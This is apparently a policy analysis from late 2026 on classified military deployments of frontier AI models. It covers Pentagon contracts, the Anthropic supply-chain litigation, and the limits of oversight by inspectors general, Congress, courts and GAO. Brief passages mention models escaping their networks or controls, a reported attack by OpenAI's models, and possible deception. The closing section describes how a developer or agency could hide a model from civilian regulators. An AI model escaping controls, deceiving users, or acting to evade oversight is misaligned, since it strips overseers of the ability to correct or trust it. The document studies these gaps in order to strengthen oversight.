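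The clause appears in a contract version numbered P00003. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that the company agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate.

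OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the document was a draft. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon proposed the language, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract doesn't include it.

Either account is possible. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and both parties to the contract give the same account. The lawyer's first answer and the lack of any draft marking support the other account. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. The final contract's wording on refusals, if any, remains unpublished.

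An agency can have a legitimate reason to request a version of a model that refuses less. A commercial chatbot might refuse to discuss explosives or nerve agents, which would make it useless to a bomb-disposal unit. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. However, a civilian overseer would learn little about such a version from tests of the public model's refusals.

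### How a model reaches an air-gapped network

A "cloud-only" model can still run on an air-gapped network, because cloud companies operate separate, disconnected data centres for the government's secret work.

Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may have cut the process to less than three months by May 2026, when it announced agreements for Secret and Top Secret networks with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and five other companies, according to an anonymous online tracker, *Pentagon Signs AI Deals with 8 Tech Firms, Excludes Anthropic*.

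A developer can supply its ordinary model, loosen the safeguards around that model, or train a derivative. The court ruling describes Claude Gov, which the military has used since March 2025, as a set of "dedicated models" for national-security users. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, Google and xAI removed some restrictions from their models, while OpenAI offered the same ChatGPT that civilians use. OpenAI says its classified deal doesn't include "guardrails off" models either.

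To run a model on a classified network, someone has to copy its weights there, on a physical drive or through a tightly controlled transfer. Who controls that copy depends on the arrangement. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the company does not share its weights. That policy can fit a classified deployment if a cloud company holds the copy and the military can only send requests to the model. Other arrangements put the weights on the customer's own machines. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three nuclear-weapons laboratories.

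Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if companies gave the government their models' weights, because it could do much more with the models. An agency with full access to the weights could remove a model's refusals or train it further on the agency's own data. The contract might forbid this, but the developer would have trouble finding out whether the agency had done it.

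*The developer may not see how people use its model.* Claude Gov assigns risk scores to the military's prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the scoring software can't block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no direct view of how the military uses the model. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, the company's CEO, whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed schoolchildren in Iran, he said he didn't know.

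OpenAI describes a very different arrangement, in which it runs and updates the safety software itself. On an air-gapped network, its cleared staff would presumably have to do this from inside the network. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI sees far more than Anthropic did, but the people with that access can't tell a regulator what they see without the government's permission.

A developer can fix a flaw in its public model within hours, but a copy on an air-gapped network may keep running with a known flaw until somebody approves and delivers the new version. The developer also can't switch that copy off remotely, which suits the military because it doesn't want a supplier to be able to stop its software during a war. But incident rules that assume a developer can find and fix a problem in its own model work poorly under these conditions.

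*The public may get no safety report on the changed version.* California's reporting duties began in January 2026, when Claude Gov was already in use. Much of what outsiders know about Claude Gov's safeguards comes from the lawsuit. If a developer supplies an unmodified model, its existing report describes the model correctly but probably doesn't cover what happens when soldiers connect it to targeting software.

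### Military versions and classified training data

A model with a military name may be the same as the commercial one. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, where Google's Gemini was already available. Officials described ChatGPT Mil as a "familiar commercial experience" tailored to the military (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It is used for planning, policy, logistics and administration, on systems approved for sensitive but unclassified information. The changes for the military could be in the model's weights, or only in the menus and security settings.

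Some of these tools are worse than what the public can buy. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where the official couldn't build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The comment was about GenAI.mil, and the classified tools could be better, but it is a reason not to assume that the military always has the strongest version.

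Training on classified data would be a larger change than a new interface. The contract passages quoted by The Intercept let the department share test datasets with the companies, but they include no explicit permission to train models on classified information. Khlaaf warned in DefenseScoop's 2025 article that unauthorized people might be able to extract military data from a model trained on it just by studying its answers. If she is right, the government would have a strong reason to classify the trained weights. That could shut out civilian testers without clearances, even if the model was no more capable than the public one.

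### What Anthropic refused to sign

In late 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic's military terms were already fairly loose, since they permitted foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

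Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. The government did not dispute an Anthropic executive's account of the meeting, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted it. According to that account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March Hegseth made the formal supply-chain-risk designations.

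Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions and couldn't see whether the military obeyed them. It would have learned of a violation only if someone had told it, and the people most likely to know of one would have been military users or contractors with clearances.

Asking how the military uses a model also turned out to be risky. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a memo by Emil Michael, the department's research chief, cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court say the company had raised concerns with Palantir, the defence software company, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about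 whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding. Whoever is right, other suppliers now have a reason not to ask.

### Two courts on a developer's influence over its model

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026). One statute is a defence procurement law, section 3252 of Title 10. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply-chain risk more broadly.

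The California court set aside the first designation on 27 August. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The government had originally argued that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after deployment, but it had abandoned most of that argument by the time of the ruling. The judge wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

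On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's ability to change Claude through updates, and did not need to find a back door. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the military will need updates because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic could use those updates to make Claude refuse some task. The statute covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that it applies even if that person has good intentions.

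Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean secret and hostile acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms, because the statute lists the word next to others such as "sabotage". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the department's demands and being called a national-security threat.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Neither depends on Anthropic being able to access a deployed copy of Claude, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision under the narrower statute. They differ mainly on whether influence over future versions counts as a risk. The appeals court has the stronger practical argument, because a developer's training choices affect what the next model will refuse, and an army has good reason to worry about that. But its reading is very broad, since every frontier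 developer trains new versions of its models. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the reading troubling and says it creates uncertainty for contractors.

OpenAI's deal makes the reasoning look odd. If OpenAI runs and updates its own safety software on classified systems, it has more day-to-day influence there than Anthropic had, and the department signed anyway. The department seems to tolerate a developer's influence as long as the developer accepts its terms. But it could use the same safeguards against OpenAI in a later dispute. A cautious supplier might therefore deliver the model without monitoring it or asking questions, which would also leave regulators with less information.

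On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### The move to other suppliers

The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other developers without waiting for the courts. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses for intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier. Vincent reports that Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

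Using several suppliers is sensible for an army, but it complicates oversight. The Anthropic lawsuit put Claude Gov's monitoring on the public record. No comparable court case has involved the models that replaced it, and the most relevant part of OpenAI's contract is blacked out.

The government could classify a contract for an ordinary chatbot because the text names a military unit, a network or a target, so secrecy is not itself evidence of a hidden model. Most of the systems in these records are versions of publicly known products. The redacted deliverables could include a model unknown to civilian overseers, but nothing in the visible text shows that they do.

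| Subject | What the public record shows | What stays redacted or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 agreements | Four companies, ceilings of $200 million each, exchange of information, classified briefings | Contents of the briefings |
| Later deliverables | The department added some | What they are |
| OpenAI's classified deal | Embedded engineers, cloud-only use, some clauses on surveillance and weapons | The full contract |
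| Oversight of OpenAI's system | A section with that title exists; OpenAI says it can verify its limits | The whole section, and any results |
| "Minimal refusal rates" | The Pentagon asked for them; both parties say the document was a draft | Any final wording on refusals |
| Google's and xAI's classified deals | The deals exist | The contracts |
| Claude Gov | Anthropic couldn't see its risk scores or the military's use | The scores, the prompts and what the military did with the answers |
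| Control of the weights | Anthropic said in 2025 that it doesn't share them | Who can alter each copy on a classified network |
| Training on classified data | Test datasets may go to the companies | Whether any company has trained a model on secrets |

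## Who can still inspect classified AI work

Several bodies, including auditors, congressional committees and courts, have a legal right to read the parts of these contracts that the public can't, and some can demand a developer's test results. All of them have limits, and some are much weaker in December 2026 than they were two years earlier.

### The agencies' own tests

The agency that uses a classified model is usually the first to check it. For weapons, the main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Military lawyers also check that new weapons are lawful. A language model that summarises intercepted calls isn't a weapon, so it doesn't need these reviews.

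In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review into law and create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But Liang considered the bill's path through Congress uncertain, and the office that would run the most realistic tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

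The June memorandum also covers AI outside weapons. It orders the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, to write standard methods for testing AI, which they will publish only "where appropriate". It also includes plans for a national-security AI test range, if Congress funds it.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees this as a move away from the Biden administration's approach, in which NIST, a civilian body, tested frontier models. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the security agencies now do more of the testing themselves and make the results a condition of the contract. The advantage is that an agency can test a model on its own network with its own secret data, but the testers answer to officials who want to use the model.

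The NSA leads the secret benchmarking and also helps secure the networks the models run on. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* sets out the NSA director's role as National Manager for national security systems.

### The budget office's rules and the 2024 framework

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the general rules for federal agencies' use of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by OMB's director, requires agencies to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, stop using it if they can't reduce the risks properly, and keep an annual inventory of their AI uses. None of these requirements applies to AI used as part of a national security system.

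The legal definition of a national security system covers systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons, as well as others critical to military or intelligence missions, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll. It also covers any system whose contents must be handled as classified at all times, so an AI assistant that only drafts emails on a Secret network would count.

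The exclusion depends on how an agency uses a model. If the Pentagon runs the same model on a classified network and on a public website, OMB's rules apply only to the website. The inventories omit more, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also excludes all AI used within the intelligence agencies, even for routine administrative tasks.

Another gap is that Vought's definition of an agency leaves out government-owned laboratories that contractors run. One of these is Los Alamos, where OpenAI planned to install a reasoning model. The rules might still cover a model that the laboratory runs on behalf of the Department of Energy.

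The Biden administration's OMB rules also excluded national security systems, according to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025). But in October 2024 President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, with a companion framework for the excluded systems. That framework, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), meant that every federal use of AI fell under either OMB's rules or its own. Agencies had to catalogue and monitor their high-impact uses, which would have given an auditor with a clearance a list to start from. The framework also banned some uses, as the privacy group EPIC notes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*.

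Trump's June memorandum rescinded both Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance", so the framework is no longer in force. The White House justified this in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) by saying that Biden's memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". EPIC objects that the replacement gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because both presidents made human commanders responsible for AI. He is right about that principle, but a general duty to obey the law is much harder to audit than a catalogue or a list of banned uses.

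OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems had until 3 September to issue a new policy for the excluded systems. The policy has to include reporting requirements and should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same date, but it doesn't require the two bodies to publish the policy or bring back the catalogue.

### Inspectors general and the privacy board

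Inspectors general are officials inside agencies who investigate waste, fraud and abuse. By law, they can see nearly all of their agency's records and subpoena documents from contractors. The Pentagon's inspector general could therefore demand a developer's own test results for a military model, which California's Office of Emergency Services can't do.

An agency's head can sometimes stop its inspector general from investigating. The Secretary of Defense may block an audit or investigation that needs access to operational plans, intelligence matters or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Congress must then be told about the decision and the reasons for it. The Director of National Intelligence and the head of the CIA have similar powers over their own inspectors general.

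Inspectors general examine how their own agencies behave, and they have no duty to check whether a developer has complied with SB 53 or the EU AI Act. They often publish an unclassified version of a report and give Congress the full one. A state regulator could learn from the public version that an agency had tested a model badly, but probably not which model.

Inspectors general have become less independent. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate anyone. The successors have the same powers, but they know that the President may dismiss them for an unwelcome report.

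The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is meant to have five members, who can see classified records to check that counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025. One of them, Travis LeBlanc, explains in an interview with Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business. The board's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirmed that it had no quorum, and by April 2026 it had one member left.

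That member had been an official in Trump's first administration. The board's staff kept publishing reports under rules the full board had adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). One report supported Section 702, the law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. A court case over two of the firings was still unresolved in November, when James urged the court to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026).

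Even a full board would oversee AI only in part. It could examine whether an agency's model searches Americans' messages lawfully, but it would have little reason to test whether the model could escape its controls. The dismissed members included Edward Felten, a computer scientist, so the board has also lost technical knowledge that few other overseers had.

### The committees of Congress

Federal law requires the intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. The armed services and appropriations committees oversee military programmes. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, although their staff do. A committee can question a developer's executives in a closed hearing, and Congress can stop paying for a programme.

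Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets separate reporting rules for special access programmes. The Pentagon can't start one until 30 days after it has notified the defence committees. It also had to send annual reports describing each programme and its cost, but that requirement ended on 31 December 2021, according to an editorial note in the code.

FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, explains that these programmes fall into three groups:

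- **Acknowledged:** officials may admit that the programme exists.
- **Unacknowledged:** the programme's existence is itself classified, but Congress still gets the normal reports.
- **Waived:** the Secretary of Defense has decided that the normal reports would harm national security, so only a few senior members receive the information.

FAS counts eight such members. The statute might allow up to twelve, because it refers to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee and defines those committees to include two appropriations subcommittees as well as the four full committees. The U.S. Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017) also gives access to the committees' staff directors and, within their oversight role, to the leaders of the intelligence committees. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can approve more people. The Department of Defense has since reissued its overall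 rules in its *Special Access Program Policy* (2024).

Section 119, as worded, lets the Secretary waive the reports but not the 30-day notice. The omission seems deliberate, because the corresponding section of the U.S. Code for the nuclear weapons agency expressly allows the notice to be waived too. The full defence committees should therefore be told, at a minimum, that a new military programme exists. However, the department may read the rule differently, and FAS describes waived programmes as exempt from the normal notification requirements altogether.

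The Pentagon can also restrict access to classified work without creating a special access programme. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* sets similar notice and waiver rules for these lighter restrictions. In an emergency, the department can start a programme under them and notify the committees within 10 days. A 2021 provision bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from reducing the defence committees' access to classified programmes, including special access programmes. It probably doesn't abolish waivers, because Congress left the waiver rules in place.

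All of these rules apply to programmes, and a programme can change a great deal without becoming a new one. Suppose the Pentagon told Congress in 2023 about a secret programme for analysing radio signals. If engineers replace its software with a frontier model in 2026, the statute doesn't clearly require a fresh notice. A committee member would have to ask about the change, and might not know that it had happened.

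A few senior members may know about a waived programme but be unable to discuss it with most of their colleagues or staff, let alone a machine-learning expert. That is a poor way to assess a frontier model. It works better for programmes whose main risks are cost and legality, which an experienced legislator can judge from a briefing.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a debate, even if they reveal a secret, though their own chamber can punish them. As a last resort, they could therefore use a debate to tell the public about a dangerous model. They have no comparable protection for a private phone call to a state regulator.

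### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has staff with clearances and a legal right to agency records. It can sue an agency that refuses to provide them, unless the records concern activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies generally don't give GAO information for reviews of their core work, such as intelligence collection and analysis, and leave that oversight to Congress's intelligence committees.

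GAO has better access to ordinary military programmes and their contractors. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with four AI developers. The law normally requires a prototype agreement worth more than $5 million to include a clause giving GAO access to the companies' records, though the head of the contracting office can waive the clause in some cases. The clause covers records, so GAO could read a developer's invoices and test reports but might need the company's cooperation to run its own tests.

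GAO usually begins an audit because a congressional committee requests it or a law requires it, and the audit can take a year or more. A frontier model might be out of date by the time the report appears. The audit could still show whether an agency knows which models it runs and whether anyone tested them, and those findings would be useful for later models too.

### The state secrets privilege

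A judge can order a company to produce documents, but the federal government can block the use of evidence that would reveal military or diplomatic secrets. This power, the state secrets privilege, comes mainly from the 1953 Supreme Court case *United States v. Reynolds*.

In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia. The widows of three civilians on board sued, but the Air Force refused to give them the accident report. The Supreme Court ruled for the government, though no judge had read the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005, partly because details about the bomber itself could have been sensitive at the time.

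*Reynolds* is a good reason to distrust a secrecy claim that no judge has checked. But it also requires the head of the department concerned to consider the matter personally before making a formal claim, and the judge to decide whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger. The judge can read the disputed evidence in private, although *Reynolds* discourages this when other information already shows the danger.

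The state secrets privilege belongs to the federal government, and a private company can neither claim nor waive it. If California's Attorney General sued a developer over a missing report, the developer couldn't keep its documents out of court by calling them state secrets. The federal government would have to intervene and claim the privilege, and a senior official would have to take responsibility for the claim. The state would then at least know that a federal secret was involved.

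A state secrets claim could also end the lawsuit. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit voted six to five to dismiss a case against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that former prisoners accused of planning flights for the CIA's secret detention programme. The government had intervened, and the majority thought the case couldn't continue without risking state secrets. SB 53 cases would probably come before judges who must follow that decision or would take it seriously.

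The privilege also affects disputes between a developer and the government. *General Dynamics v. United States*, decided in 2011, was about the A-12, a stealth aircraft that the Navy had cancelled after delays. The Navy wanted $1.35 billion back from its two contractors. They replied that the government had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about stealth, and they claimed about $1.2 billion themselves. Nobody could test their defence in court without revealing secrets, so the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that neither side could collect from the other.

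A contractual limit on how an agency uses a model is weaker than it looks, because the developer may be unable to enforce it in court. Suppose a contract forbids an agency to remove the model's refusals, and the developer believes the agency has done so on a classified network. If the only proof is secret, a court might refuse to decide the dispute. The developer could still stop supplying new versions if the contract allowed it.

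### Freedom of information requests

The first exemption in the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold information properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. Judges may read withheld records in private, but they usually give great weight to an agency's sworn explanation.

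Lawsuits under the Act can still produce useful material, as The Intercept's did. To withhold a contract that is sensitive but unclassified, the agency has to rely on another exemption, such as the one for trade secrets. But the Act only covers records that an agency holds, so nobody can use it to request a developer's internal test results unless the developer gave them to the government.

A state regulator can file a Freedom of Information Act request like anyone else. The Act bars American intelligence agencies from releasing records to foreign government bodies, which probably include the EU's AI Office. Both could read the same records if a journalist obtained and published them.

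### Directors and employees

The people who know most about a classified model often work for its developer. Cleared safety researchers, such as OpenAI's, are among the few people who can compare a classified version with the public one, but they can't share the results with uncleared colleagues.

Most of a company's directors may lack access to its classified work. Federal rules require clearances for certain key people, such as the senior manager responsible for classified work and the security officer. The company can keep its clearance without clearing other directors if the board passes a formal resolution excluding them from access. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the excluded directors must still try in good faith to monitor the company's central risks, which could include a model they can't ask about in detail.

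A board can reduce this problem by appointing directors who are eligible for access. OpenAI's board appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, in 2024. A director with his background will understand a classified briefing better than most, though past service doesn't automatically give anyone access to a current programme. He also has to be careful about what he tells the rest of the board. The uncleared directors can reasonably insist on unclassified facts, such as how many models are outside the company's normal safety process and who approved them.

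The developer may have little leverage. The White House's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a classified model may therefore need the government's approval before fixing it.

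Employees who want to report a danger have several protected channels. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, staff and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has another seven days to send the concern to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't pass it on, the employee can contact the committees directly, but must follow the agency's instructions for doing so securely.

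An urgent concern can be a serious problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. Differences of opinion about public policy don't count. A model that had broken out of its network would clearly qualify. A researcher who thought a model might deceive its users, but had only mixed test results, could have more trouble showing that the concern qualifies.

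A separate law protects employees of military contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" connected with a contract to an inspector general, GAO, a member of Congress or certain others. It generally doesn't cover work for intelligence agencies, which have their own rules. Neither of these laws, nor SB 53's whistleblower chapter, allows an employee to give classified information to a state office or the EU.

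Retaliation is hard to prevent in classified work. An agency can suspend an employee's clearance, and the employee may then lose their job. Federal law forbids agencies from doing this to punish a protected report, but the employee usually has to appeal first within the executive branch.

### Investors and section 13(b)(3)(A)

Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act normally requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3)(A), which Congress added in 1977, can lift these duties for matters concerning US national security.

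The conditions are fairly strict. The company must be cooperating with the head of a federal department or agency responsible for the matter and acting on that person's specific, written directive. The President must have authorised the agency head to issue such directives. In 2006 President George W. Bush gave this authority to the Director of National Intelligence. Each directive must state the facts and circumstances it applies to, and expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing.

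Suppose a listed company spends $300 million on a secret training run for an intelligence agency. With a valid directive, it could record the cost under a misleading heading without breaking the bookkeeping rule. Its investors and ordinary auditors might then not know the project existed.

The exemption applies only to section 13(b)(2). It doesn't excuse a company from filing annual reports, allow it to defraud investors, or affect its duties under AI laws. A company with false books may find it difficult to file accurate accounts, so record-keeping and reporting are harder to separate in practice than on paper. A separate Securities and Exchange Commission rule keeps classified information out of public filings. Section 13(b)(2) doesn't apply to privately held companies that don't have to report to the Commission.

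Each agency head must keep a file of these directives and send the intelligence committees a summary every October. The committees are therefore more likely than anyone else outside the executive branch to learn that a company has used the provision. There is no public count of the directives, and no public evidence that an AI developer has ever received one.

### Who has both access and technical skill?

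A serious assessment of a frontier model takes specialists, a lot of computing power and time. An assessor of a classified model would also need a clearance and access to the network it runs on, and should preferably have the developer's records of its changes to the model.

The NSA comes closest to having all of this, at least for hacking. The developers' cleared safety staff may know more about the models. But the NSA may be using the model it assesses, and the safety staff work for the company that sells it.

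Among the more independent bodies, the Pentagon's inspector general and GAO have the best combination of access and auditing experience. GAO has a science and technology team and published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. Neither office seems to have enough specialists to test a frontier model thoroughly on its own. They could hire experts or borrow them from another agency if those experts could get clearances and hadn't worked on the model.

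The June memorandum sets out plans for a reserve of AI experts from outside government, who could help inspect classified AI work. So far they are meant to support federal work on AI and national security, and the memorandum doesn't make them available to auditors or Congress. Nguyen wants Congress to pay for independent evaluation and write the memorandum's safeguards into law. Horowitz adds that accountability inside the chain of command depends on leaders who respect outside checks, and he doubts that everyone will trust the current White House to do so.

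| Overseer | What it may see | Can it tell a civilian AI regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency testers, including the NSA | The model, its use and classified test results | Only what the agency approves |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all agency records and, by subpoena, contractors' documents, unless the agency head blocks the inquiry | Unclassified findings |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records on counterterrorism programmes; one member left in April 2026 | Unclassified findings |
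| Intelligence and defence committees | Most classified programmes in their area | Unclassified findings; members can't be prosecuted for what they say in debate |
| Senior committee members | Waived programmes as well | Hardly anything, except by the same route |
| GAO | Military programmes and many contractors' records, but little core intelligence work | Unclassified reports |
| Courts | Evidence in a lawsuit, unless the government successfully claims the privilege | Public rulings |
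| Press and public | Records that agencies release, often with redactions | Yes |
| Cleared employees | The projects they need to know about | No classified information |
| Directors without clearances | Unclassified company information | Yes, within the company's confidentiality rules |
| Investors | Public filings without classified information | Yes, but they may know less than the regulator |

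## How a model could be kept from civilian overseers under an exemption

Most people who can inspect a classified model are not allowed to tell a civilian AI regulator what they find. A company, an agency or a small group inside either could try to use this restriction to hide a model from the regulator. An agency has many legal ways to do this, while a company acting alone has few. Both would find a new base model much harder to hide than a derivative of a known one.

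### A company cites a contract to avoid a report

Suppose a developer's newest model does badly in the developer's safety tests. The developer supplies the model to a federal agency under a contract with a confidentiality clause and lets its own researchers use it too. It publishes no report and will cite the contract if anyone asks why.

To keep the model from civilian overseers in California, the company would have to rely on section 5(d) of SB 53, under which the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York has no such clause, so there the company would have to redact most of its report or claim immunity as a federal contractor. In the EU, it would need the exclusion for military, defence and national-security systems, but its researchers' everyday use of the model would probably disqualify it.

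The agency has to agree to the confidentiality term, but its officials need not know how the company is using it. Inside the company, the lawyers have to accept a generous reading of the contract, and the people who ran the safety tests have to keep quiet. The lawyers, the testers and the agency's contracting office would all know about the model.

The company's main difficulty is that it doesn't control the secret. It can't classify information or claim the state secrets privilege. If California's Attorney General sued, the company would have to show a court the contract, and a term that protects the agency's use of the model wouldn't excuse the company's silence about the researchers' use. The agency might not support the company either, because an official who wants to protect a hacking tool has little reason to defend a supplier that used the same contract to hide a bad test result.

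A civilian overseer might notice that a research paper, a benchmark result or a customer's announcement mentions a model that no transparency report describes. The missing report wouldn't prove wrongdoing, because SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a model that stays in the lab. But the state would have a specific question to ask the developer, and a false answer about catastrophic risk can lead to a penalty.

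### An agency orders a model in secret

An intelligence agency could avoid most of these difficulties. Suppose it wants a model for breaking into foreign networks, and an official with the necessary authority classifies the model's existence. Federal law then forbids the developer from telling California or New York about it, so the agency doesn't need section 5(d) or the redaction rules. If the model never reaches the European market, the AI Act doesn't apply either.

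The classification has to be valid. It should be valid for a derivative that a company trains on the agency's secret reports, but probably not for a base model that the company trained with its own money for its own products. If the agency paid for a new base model instead, Congress's appropriations committees should see the cost, at least in outline.

Keeping the model from civilian overseers requires the cooperation of the official who classifies it, the company's senior managers, a cleared team of engineers and whoever runs the chips. A senior official would also have to approve a special access programme, or a directive letting a listed company disguise the cost in its books, and congressional committees should be told about either. Some members of Congress would therefore probably know about the project, but they have no duty to check whether the developer obeys a state's AI law.

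A regulator would be unlikely to uncover this arrangement by asking questions, but an accident could expose it. If the model got into a hospital's network, the hospital could report the attack without knowing what had caused it, as Hugging Face did in July before OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Cleared employees could also report the arrangement to an inspector general or Congress, and a new administration might not want to keep its predecessor's secret.

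An overseer might also notice that a developer had large government revenue with no known product to explain it, or far more chips than its declared models could use. The chip evidence is only useful for detecting a large training run.

### How many chips a hidden model needs

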